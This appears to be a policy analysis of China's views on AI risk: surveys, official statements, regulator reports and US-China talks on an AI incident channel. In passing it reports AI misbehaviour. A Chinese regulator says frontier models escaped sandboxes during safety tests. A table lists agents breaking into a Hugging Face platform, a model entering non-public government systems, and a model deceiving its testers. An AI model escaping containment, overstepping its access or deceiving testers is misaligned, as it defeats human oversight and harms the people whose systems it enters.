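Careers of this kind probably affect which questions people study. A professor needs publications, students and grants, which are easier to get by working on problems with a measurable result, such as a new jailbreak or a better benchmark. Labenz found the Chinese work less speculative than the American and more concerned with reliability. One professor with many safety papers told him that colleagues didn't read *AI 2027*, an American scenario of runaway AI progress, because it was "too political". Chinese academics may therefore be slower than Americans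 to start on an unpopular idea but quicker to take up one that officials have endorsed, which would help explain why Chinese universities moved into the field so fast.

The new Tsinghua hub could loosen these limits. Its organisers said the money came from neither the government nor the university, which suggests private donors, but Labenz didn't learn who provided it. The hub plans to host foreign researchers and to pay for students to work abroad. One of its five founding board members is a European professor who is moving to Beijing.

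### What surveys say about experts

No large survey seems to have asked a representative sample of Chinese AI researchers about severe risks. Foreigners rely instead on profiles of prominent scientists, such as those in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* One scientist profiled is Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, who was already writing about advanced AI in 2015. Such profiles are good evidence that some senior scientists are seriously concerned, but they can't show how common that concern is, because they leave out scientists who have said nothing about the subject.

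The closest comparison comes from a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, in which Katja Grace and her co-authors asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave an even chance of this within 30 years, and those who took theirs in North America gave an even chance within 74 years. People who expect powerful AI sooner might also worry about it more, but the published comparison covered only timing.

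### What surveys say about the public

| Survey | Question or statement | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, April–May 2024, online | AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | 83% agree | 39% agree |
| Edelman, 2025, online | Trust in AI | 72% | 32% |
| Pew Research Center, August 2024, 5,410 American adults | AI's effect on the country over the next 20 years | Not asked | 17% positive |

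Sampling exaggerates the gap but doesn't fully explain it. Ipsos warns that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the population, and such people are the most likely to have gained from AI. Pew, by contrast, recruits its American panel from a random sample of addresses. The Ipsos question is also about products, so someone who likes a translation app but fears superintelligence could agree with it.

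There is less evidence on regulation. In April 2023 the Center for Long-term AI, which Yi Zeng founded, polled 566 people in China about the American open letter that called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. About nine in ten supported an ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in public services, but only a little over a quarter supported the pause. The sample was small and not random, and Zeng had signed the letter, so the percentages are a rough guide at best. The drop between the two questions is more informative, because the same people answered both. It suggests that support for strict rules is broad as long as the question doesn't mention slowing AI down.

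People can be optimistic about AI and still support regulating it, since someone who expects to use AI every day has more reason to want it checked. Many Chinese users have also watched the government act against online fraud and the mistreatment of delivery workers, and may expect new rules to make AI more useful to them. Americans often want regulation because they are pessimistic about AI. In Pew's survey, 58 percent worried more that their government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Public support for regulation therefore doesn't distinguish the two countries well, though the reasons for it might.

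### What respondents may hold back

The explanation from trust in government has a weakness, because that trust is what Chinese respondents have most reason to overstate. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested for such overstatement in a 2024 study using list experiments. In a list experiment, half of the respondents see a list of harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same list plus one sensitive statement. If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.4, then about 60 percent agree with the sensitive one, though nobody has revealed their own answer. More than 90 percent of people said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but the list experiments put support at 50 to 70 percent.

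Opinions about AI are less dangerous to express than opinions about the Party, so the distortion is probably smaller. It would also vary by question. Hardly anyone risks trouble by saying that chatbots make mistakes, but respondents may be reluctant to say that the government can't control AI, because AI is a national priority. They could also overstate their support for strict regulation, since that position matches official policy.

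Pressure can lead researchers to express more concern than they feel, or less. Since Xi began to speak about loss of control, a paper that mentions it has been easy to defend. Even before then, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* warned that a line in a Beijing academic's paper doesn't mean the intelligentsia takes the subject seriously. But a scientist who thought China should stop building frontier models would have good reason to keep quiet. American researchers also have reasons to be cautious about what they say, especially if they hold shares in their employer.

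Survey wording can mislead even when everyone answers honestly. A Chinese question about AI *anquan* may make one person think of stolen personal data and another of machines that escape control. A useful survey would describe particular events, such as an AI system copying itself to avoid being shut down, and ask Chinese and American samples how likely and how serious each one is. A list experiment on whether the government could stop such an event would show how much respondents were concealing their views.

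## Official statements as evidence of what China's leaders want

Nobody can survey China's leaders, so outsiders have to work from speeches, plans and ministers' published articles, and compare them with what the government does. Two disputes depend on this evidence: whether the Chinese state is racing to build AI that exceeds human ability, and whether it takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously.

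### How analysts read the texts

Analysts usually start with the speaker's rank, because officials across the country have to respond to a phrase from Xi Jinping but can ignore one from a professor. In November 2025, for example, experts working under the World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration organises, published a report that warned of risks to human survival and proposed international procedures for halting dangerous models. But the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI. Concordia AI concluded that experts were driving the discussion of frontier risks there and that top leaders had not yet joined it.

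Leaders' speeches consist largely of stock phrases, so a change in wording is probably deliberate. Chinese AI policy has used the word "controllable" (*kekong*) for years. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies explains in DigiChina that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" (*shikong*) is rarer and harder to read as a demand for Chinese-made chips.

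Analysts then check whether ministries and provinces repeat the phrase in their own plans, and whether anyone gets money or staff to act on it. Only money and staff come close to a costly signal, meaning one that leaders would be unlikely to send if they didn't mean it. A speech by Xi commits him a little, since officials may act on it and foreigners can quote it back to him.

### Five texts from 2024 to 2026

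| Text | Issued by | What it is evidence of | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision on reform, July 2024 | Party Central Committee | AI safety is a task for the state | Which risks the Party meant |
| Study session on AI, April 2025 | Politburo, led by Xi | Xi wants monitoring and emergency response | What the members argued about |
| "AI Plus" plan, August 2025 | State Council | Beijing wants AI used throughout the economy | Whether it also wants superhuman AI |
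| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | National People's Congress | General AI is an official interest | How much Beijing will spend on it |
| Speech in Shanghai, 17 July 2026 | Xi | Loss of control concerns the top leader | Whether anyone must act on it |

The 2024 decision called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. This call appears in a passage on public safety, alongside food, medicines and biosecurity, which suggests the drafters saw AI as a possible hazard to the public as well as a source of forbidden content. But it is one clause in a very long document, and it does not name a particular danger.

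At the April 2025 session, Xi said AI brought unprecedented risks as well as unprecedented opportunities, and called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Later official statements have repeated this language, which makes it stronger evidence of what China's leaders want. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* finds that the plan's safety passages closely follow what Xi said in 2025, though they describe general mechanisms and give little detail on specific risks. Xi also used almost the same words again in Shanghai.

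The AI Plus plan is about adoption. It set a target of 70 percent AI penetration within two years, according to China Media Project. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told a panel at Davos that the document mentions neither artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) nor chips, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*. Gong inferred from this that the government emphasizes adoption more, but added that it understood the importance of both. Beijing plainly cares about chips, so a topic's absence from the plan is weak evidence that the government considers it unimportant.

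The five-year plan does mention general AI, in a clause saying that China would "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, though a Politburo meeting had called for attention to it in April 2023. "Explore" is a cautious verb in a Chinese plan, and this one reserves "extraordinary measures" for technological self-reliance. A forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, complains that the clause takes up less than half a sentence in 140 pages and infers that the drafters probably didn't understand what AGI would mean. The drafters may also have meant something more modest, because the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can simply mean general-purpose AI.

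Xi's speech, published as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), was his first in person at the Shanghai conference. The first of his four proposals was openness, and he encouraged open source and sharing. The second was to keep AI "always under human control", and near the end he called for measures to "forestall loss of control". Arcesati says this was his first known use of "loss of control" about AI specifically. He had used the phrase in January, at a Politburo session on future technologies in general.

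Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted that Xi gave safety a prominent place in the speech, whereas Chinese leaders used to leave it until the end or mention it in passing. Xi also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which Arcesati thinks could reflect worry that AI systems themselves might behave unpredictably. She is cautious about this interpretation because an essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech had defined human control much more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI.

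The costly-signal test is less encouraging. Xi's specific promises were 5,000 training places for developing countries, AI cooperation centres with six regional organisations, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, all of which spread Chinese AI abroad. He announced no money, institution or deadline for preventing loss of control over AI.

### What the agencies say about the same risk

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, is unusually explicit about priorities. Its November 2025 report ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gives data leaks by chatbots medium priority because they are likely but not very severe. It gives loss of control of an AGI medium-to-low priority because, although the harm would be very severe, it is unlikely in the near term and the technology is immature.

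This ranking is a better guide to official thinking than most speeches because ranking risks means placing some below others, while a speaker can call them all serious. According to ChinAI, the report's four authors came from the industry ministry, the police ministry, CAICT and an industry alliance, so it probably reflects more than one office's opinion, though it isn't a government decision.

CAICT's testing fits its ranking. Its safety benchmark covered a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity" in April 2024, but the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, according to ChinAI.

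The ranking also depends on a forecast, so the same method would move loss of control up the list if officials came to think it was likely soon. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reports that Wang Lihong, a deputy bureau head at the Cyberspace Administration, warned in September 2026 that frontier models had already broken out of sandboxes during safety tests and got into real systems outside them. CAICT has published a long safety report every year since 2023, so the next one should show whether these incidents changed its ranking.

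Wang's remarks on biology were milder than they can sound in summary, as in Concordia AI's brief on the regulator's warnings, whose headline cites loss of control and "AIxBio" risks. In Global Times' account, Wang said AI had lowered barriers in fields such as biology and genetics and might lead to more breaches of research ethics. Such breaches could include work on dangerous pathogens, but the remark is not a warning about biological weapons. Wang also accused unnamed countries of publishing misleading tests to discredit other countries' models, which suggests that American test results would not persuade the agency.

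(Biology is not the only weapons risk that officials have mentioned. A government white paper on arms control in November 2025 described the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals as an increasingly prominent risk, but its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues did not mention dangers from AI.)

The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, outranks Wang and has different worries. His article of 13 September 2026 appeared in a journal run by the Cyberspace Administration. TechRadar's *'New arena for strategic rivalry'* lists five risks from it: hostile forces using AI to divide the population, attacks on infrastructure, data leaks, a development gap and espionage. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) lists six, including a threat to the political regime. Chen also named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as dangers to Chinese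 infrastructure, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. The risks on TechRadar's list come mostly from people and governments using AI against China, and none involves an AI system acting on its own.

### The case that Beijing mainly wants AI in use

The best argument that China is not racing to superhuman AI is that its companies spend far less on AI than American ones. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts this year's announced AI spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion, an average of more than $160 billion each. Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese spenders, promised in February 2025 to invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in AI and cloud computing over three years. Per year, that is about a ninth of the American companies' average. Low spending can also result from a shortage of money and chips, so it is better evidence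 of what China can do than of what it wants.

How Beijing uses its chips is more informative. A state that expected the first superhuman AI to decide the contest between great powers would probably pool its chips for a few very large training runs, but China's remain scattered among many companies and regions. Beijing also restricted H20 imports even though China is short of chips. That makes more sense if leaders are planning for self-sufficiency over a decade than if they expect the contest to be decided in two or three years.

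The national plans fit this reading. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* finds that the five-year plan prioritizes broad deployment rather than focusing only on frontier innovation. Concordia AI notes that much of the five-year plan's AI language repeats the AI Plus plan nearly word for word. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

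### The case that China is aiming higher

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that Beijing doesn't have to choose between adoption and AGI. The state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and it expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products. Jamestown quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal.

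Founders' statements like this are good evidence about their companies. Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie told employees in July 2026 that the company would spend the next two years on AI systems that can improve themselves, an effort he called the "Touch High Project", according to *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. He also promised to spend billions of dollars on interpretability, but Z.ai is unprofitable and there is no public sign of where it would get the money.

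Founders' goals are weaker evidence of the Party's aims. Wu runs a private company and has customers and shareholders to impress. Qian warns that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, and people can just as easily mistake a company's ambitions for the state's.

Some evidence concerns the state itself. Mint reports that Beijing reacted to Mythos with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match Mythos's ability to find security flaws. That is racing, but only for one military and intelligence capability. Beijing has also let Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad for frontier training, so its preference for domestic chips has limits. According to China Media Project, the State Council's first national AI plan, written in 2017, put China's international standing ahead of economic growth and security among the benefits.

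Some spending that appears aimed at adoption could also lead to general AI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a Chinese approach in which an AI "brain" learns by acting in the physical world through a body. The five-year plan mentions embodied AI and general AI in the same sentence. A subsidy for factory robots could therefore be evidence of either goal, and budgets won't show which unless they include the robots' intended use.

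Overall, the evidence fits a state that wants wide adoption of AI, independence from foreign suppliers and models close to the American frontier. It doesn't fit a crash programme to build superintelligence first, although several leading Chinese companies are openly trying to build it. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents this dispute as a conversation between a believer and a sceptic. Each is partly right, because "China" can mean the Politburo or a company such as Z.ai. The companies' aims may matter more for safety, because a private project to build self-improving AI is dangerous whether or not the state ordered it, and no published text indicates that Beijing would stop one. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed giving the State Council explicit power to suspend such work, which suggests he thinks existing law is inadequate.

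### Promising signals and regime security

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is the most convenient collection of evidence that China would cooperate. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants an international halt to superintelligence. Seven of its twelve entries are statements by Chinese leaders or diplomats, or agreements they joined. For instance, China's ambassador told the UN Security Council in 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the seven-person Politburo Standing Committee, said at Davos in 2025 that reckless competition would lead to a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect.

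The other five entries concern scientists and scholars. The Beijing scientist Yi Zeng appears in four of them, so the five are weaker evidence of broad concern than their number suggests. MIRI set out to collect promising statements, so the memo can't show how typical they are. Its last quotation from Xi's speech ends just before he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Mint reads that sentence, which is in the same paragraph as Xi's remarks on human control, as a criticism of American chip controls.

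Critics object that when the Party says "safety", it mostly means the security of the regime. China Media Project examined sample test questions marketed as a supplement to the official chatbot standard. The questions treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power and some academic research as possible terrorism. The project then asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models recommended none and praised the government's work. Alibaba's model named some programmes but also praised the government's work.

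The sacrifices Beijing has been willing to make support the critics. In 2023, regulators delayed Chinese chatbots while they finished rules that were largely about content. Chinese companies were already well behind, so the delay is credible evidence that Beijing cares about political control. Beijing has not yet imposed a comparable delay over the risk of losing control of AI. Voluntary promises have also gone unmet, as none of the Chinese companies that signed the 2024 Seoul safety commitments had fulfilled them when AI Frontiers published *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

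But the critics' evidence that officials care about regime security doesn't rule out other concerns. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote on the regulator's website that the safety framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. The Party's desire for control also gives it reason to fear AI that nobody controls. Its interests differ more from those of foreign safety researchers where AI would strengthen the state. China Media Project points out that some Western researchers count AI-assisted censorship and manipulation by authoritarian governments among the catastrophic risks, and the Party is unlikely to share that concern.

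Lu offers another explanation for the recent change. As Chinese models approach the frontier, Beijing has more reason to worry about them and to sound responsible to foreign customers. Either motive would produce the same speeches. Spending on tests that foreigners never see would be better evidence of worry, though outsiders would have trouble finding it.

### How Beijing answered the calls to slow down

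Amodei published his first pacing essay on Saturday, 12 September 2026. Global Times, a Party newspaper, soon called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. On Monday, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The commerce ministry also criticised the essay, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

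A day later, Guo was asked about the same American calls and about China's view of the risks. This time he said of AI that countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He also cited the safety framework that Chinese authorities had released that Monday. Both governments rejected a slowdown, but President Trump also dismissed the danger, calling the fear of an AI takeover a hoax that week.

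Outside analysts disagreed about how much room this left for agreement. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies and called AI a "core sovereignty capability", according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told The Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people might assume.

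The reaction can't show whether Beijing would reject every slowdown, because this proposal came with chip controls and other measures to keep China behind. An offer that limited both countries' companies equally and left out chip controls would be a fairer test. The reaction does count against the suspicion that Beijing hoped to overtake the Americans while they paused, since a government with that hope had a reason to encourage them, or at least to keep quiet. Trump said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, but Chinese officials attacked its most prominent proposal within two days. However, they may have judged that the chip controls would hurt them more than a short American pause would help.

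Some Chinese engineers made a simpler objection, telling the Wall Street Journal that their models were months or more behind and that an existential threat seemed distant. If they are right about the lag, they may take the danger more seriously as their models improve, though competition would give them less reason to stop.

When the second round of American essays appeared, three senior Chinese experts discussed them at a forum in Hong Kong. The Free Press Journal's headline, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, overstates their rank, since they advise the government or run institutes. Gao Wen, who directs a state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national AI advisory committee, said that "development is paramount". Gong Ke said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI development, rather than powerful people with vested interests, and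 called for mandatory incident reporting.

Gao would accept some limits on systems that could exceed their original design or rewrite their own goals. This concern is close to Amodei's and more specific than anything in Xi's speech. But Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If so, a rule like Gao's could take effect too late, unless regulators also restricted some systems that had not yet crossed their limits.

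## The record of talks and agreements with China

An American government that accepted limits like Gao's would want to know whether China would keep them too. The best evidence is the two governments' past dealings. Since 2023, they have held official talks on AI and agreed in writing on one substantive principle, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They have also agreed to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents, but it doesn't seem to be running yet.

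| Meeting | What they agreed | Form | Do the two accounts match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | To hold government talks on AI | Separate summaries | Yes |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing specific | Separate summaries | On tone, but not on what mattered |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Separate summaries | Yes |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold an AI dialogue | Officials' remarks afterwards | On the dialogue, but not clearly on its subject |
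| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Separate lists of results | Mostly |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions | An American minister's television interview | No |

### From Woodside to Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The White House said they had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks, and China's foreign ministry listed an AI dialogue among the results. Neither government's summary contained a pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command, which some newspapers had predicted.

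The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In its summary, the United States said it had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. China said in its own summary that it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance. Both governments called the meeting constructive, but they did not hold a second one.

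One reason is that the two sides wanted different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China treated the earlier dialogue as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, as it had with past climate talks with Washington. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, saw it as a specialised channel for managing risk. American officials also complained that the Chinese delegation had too many diplomats and too few technical experts. The American election campaign followed, and then a trade war in 2025. It isn't clear which of these factors mattered most.

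In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. An official Chinese summary echoed the White House's statement, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The commitment probably required little change from either side, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. But Beijing had long resisted any nuclear arms talks and had suspended the latest ones that July over American arms sales to Taiwan, so American officials could not use such talks to ask how China applied the principle.

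The two governments did not hold another official AI session until September 2026, 28 months after Geneva.

### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. Bessent's description is compatible with the ministry's but much narrower. The summit also eased some trade disputes, with Washington loosening some chip controls and Beijing suspending its controls on rare earths until November, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

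Planning for the talks lasted through the summer. Quartz (2026) reported that by July the governments had not settled who would attend or what they would discuss, but that China wanted technical talks rather than political ones. If so, China had moved towards the kind of talks the US had wanted in Geneva.

The first discussion was part of a trade negotiation. On 20 September, Bessent and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met a team led by Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua (2026), citing Deutsche Welle.

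Trump and Xi approved the plan in Washington later that week. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold another AI dialogue in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The White House published the AI results in a fact sheet on 25 September, and Beijing included them in an eight-point list the next day, but the two governments issued no joint text. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

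The two accounts differ in smaller ways. The White House calls the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while Beijing calls it the AI dialogue. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向*. The governments also disagree about whether the dialogue has started. China's commerce ministry said the first session took place in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. But the American administration described the November session as the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

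Trump's remarks make the American commitment hard to judge. At the end of the summit he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China. Three days later, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题*, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because that would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals. An incident channel doesn't require joint governance, so he may see no contradiction between supporting one and making these remarks. But Chinese negotiators who doubt that Washington would honour a larger agreement can cite them.

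The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November produced the weakest evidence of an agreement. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The second promise is much narrower, because it might require only that a general approve the campaign, while the first would apply even to a drone choosing a target.

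VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry said AI should stay under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Xi may have said what Bessent reported, but Beijing has not publicly committed to it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored.

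### The session due in November

China's commerce ministry had said the next session would take place before the end of November. Taiwan's United Daily News (2026) reported on 21 November that the two sides had confirmed it for the 27th. By early December there seemed to be no press report that the session had taken place, been rescheduled or been cancelled.

The officials may have met quietly or fallen behind schedule. They may also have counted their conversations in Shenzhen as the session, since Bessent had said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But China's commerce ministry does announce meetings of this kind. It reported a Beijing meeting of a farm-trade working group under the new Board of Trade the day after the meeting finished, according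 to Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade*. The lack of an announcement is therefore weak evidence that the AI session was delayed.

A delay of a few weeks would not matter much by itself. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. If they don't mention the dialogue there, the dialogue will look more like the Geneva talks.

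### How a warning would reach the other government

The governments have published almost nothing about how the channel would work. The steps below are based mostly on what experts told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

1. A developer finds that one of its systems has done something serious, such as entering another organisation's network, and tells its own government. Paul Triolo said each country would first need a domestic system that required major AI companies to do this. Neither country has a complete one yet.
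2. Officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to the other country, which requires an agreed threshold.
3. A designated office sends the warning. Triolo thinks dedicated technical staff would have to do this, either in existing safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.
4. The other government checks its own networks, alerts anyone who might be affected, and replies. If the incident involved nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks it should quickly reach both leaders.
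5. The two sides exchange information until the incident is over, and perhaps keep a record of it.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that no public document specifies who would staff the channel, which incidents count or what either side must do after a warning. The threshold matters most, and people involved in the talks or close to them have suggested at least three, which would cover different incidents. The table assumes that the victim is in the other country.

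| Incident | Unauthorised access by an agent (Triolo) | Serious physical or economic harm (Kyle Chan, Brookings) | Threat to national security (Bessent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into a private AI platform, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face | Yes | Probably not | Unclear |
| A model enters non-public parts of a government statistics service, as OpenAI's did in Australia in June 2026 | Yes | No | Unclear |
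| An accidental AI cyberattack shuts down a hospital | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| A model deceives its testers but stays inside the company | No | No | Probably not |

None of the three would clearly cover the last case, so the channel would tell safety researchers little about near misses.

The most detailed Chinese proposal appears in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account run by China's state broadcaster. It cites people involved in the negotiations and says the two sides should first agree on what counts as a major risk or a severe loss of control. They should then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a side that fails to report. This proposal is more demanding than anything Bessent has described in public. He has listed pre-release testing and human authority over important decisions as topics,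 but China's public summary mentioned neither. Gilad Abiri argued in a Caixin column (2026) that what developers must do before release should be the next topic.

A government also has reason not to warn others that a model has escaped, because it would have to admit that the model exists and can escape. The recipient also has to believe the warning. If a Chinese company's agent damaged an American power grid, American officials might suspect a deliberate attack, even if China called it an accident, because a deliberate attacker would say the same. Regular exchanges about minor incidents would help by giving officials some experience of whether the other side's reports were true.

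### The record of earlier hotlines

The United States and China have had a direct line between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. The lines themselves have worked, but Chinese officials have often not answered when the Americans most wanted to talk. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the American ambassador could not reach senior Chinese officials for hours. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the White House's Asia coordinator, said that hotline calls had rung in an empty room for hours. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined a call between the two countries' defence ministers.

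China has also cut off contact to punish the United States. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several military channels, and most did not resume until after the Woodside summit in November 2023. Chinese officials have compared crisis lines to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed, because they think a reliable line would make American forces less afraid to operate near China. Chinese officers also often need political approval before they can say anything.

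Better examples are the calls General Mark Milley made to his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, in October 2020 and January 2021 to say that the United States was not about to attack. Li took both calls. The two men had met before, and staff had arranged the calls in advance.

The AI channel might work better than the military ones. An escaped AI agent could harm both countries and wouldn't involve a territorial dispute, so Beijing has less reason to punish Washington by ignoring a warning. Bessent and He also oversee the channel, and their trade talks have survived worse quarrels than the military contacts have. But trade officials know little about AI agents, and either side could use the channel as leverage in trade talks. Triolo expects it to remain useful in tense periods only if both sides can protect the sensitive information they send.

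### Unofficial talks and the safety association

Experts kept meeting while official talks were suspended. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of dialogues at think tanks and universities. The best-known series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, produced a statement in Beijing in March 2024, signed by leading Chinese and Western scientists. It proposed red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, helps build weapons or deceives its creators. Brookings and Tsinghua University have run another dialogue, on AI in national security, since 2019 and have drafted a shared glossary.

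These texts are the clearest results. It is much harder to show that unofficial talks changed a government's policy. The Lima statement is the best candidate for such a change, because experts in the Brookings dialogue had discussed AI and nuclear weapons for years before the presidents did. But American officials had also pressed Beijing on the subject directly, and no public document shows what persuaded Xi. Participants have reason to claim credit for the statement, since their funding depends on such results.

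Unofficial talks have probably been most useful in helping each side understand the other. Many Chinese participants advise their government and can convey a view without committing the government to it. They can also give foreigners the wrong impression of the government's views, because Beijing is less likely to send people who think AI safety is an American trick.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, which mainly represents China abroad, could in theory connect the experts to an official channel. It could host a discussion of an incident but not investigate one, because it wasn't set up to test models and has no known power to demand information from a company. China's national computer emergency team would probably be a better choice for handling warnings, since it already exchanges information about cyberattacks with its foreign counterparts.

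### The UN and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China prefers to work through the United Nations. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries to use AI, and each country co-sponsored the other's resolution. In 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 members and a yearly global dialogue on AI governance. The panel and the dialogue can collect evidence and draw attention to risks, but they have no power to inspect laboratories or limit models.

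The United States has since moved away from UN governance of AI. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". China still wants the UN to have a central role. This position has few drawbacks for China, because UN bodies work slowly and most of their members want access to AI more than limits on it. Neither country has been willing to commit itself on military AI. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on responsible military use, but the United States and China did not.

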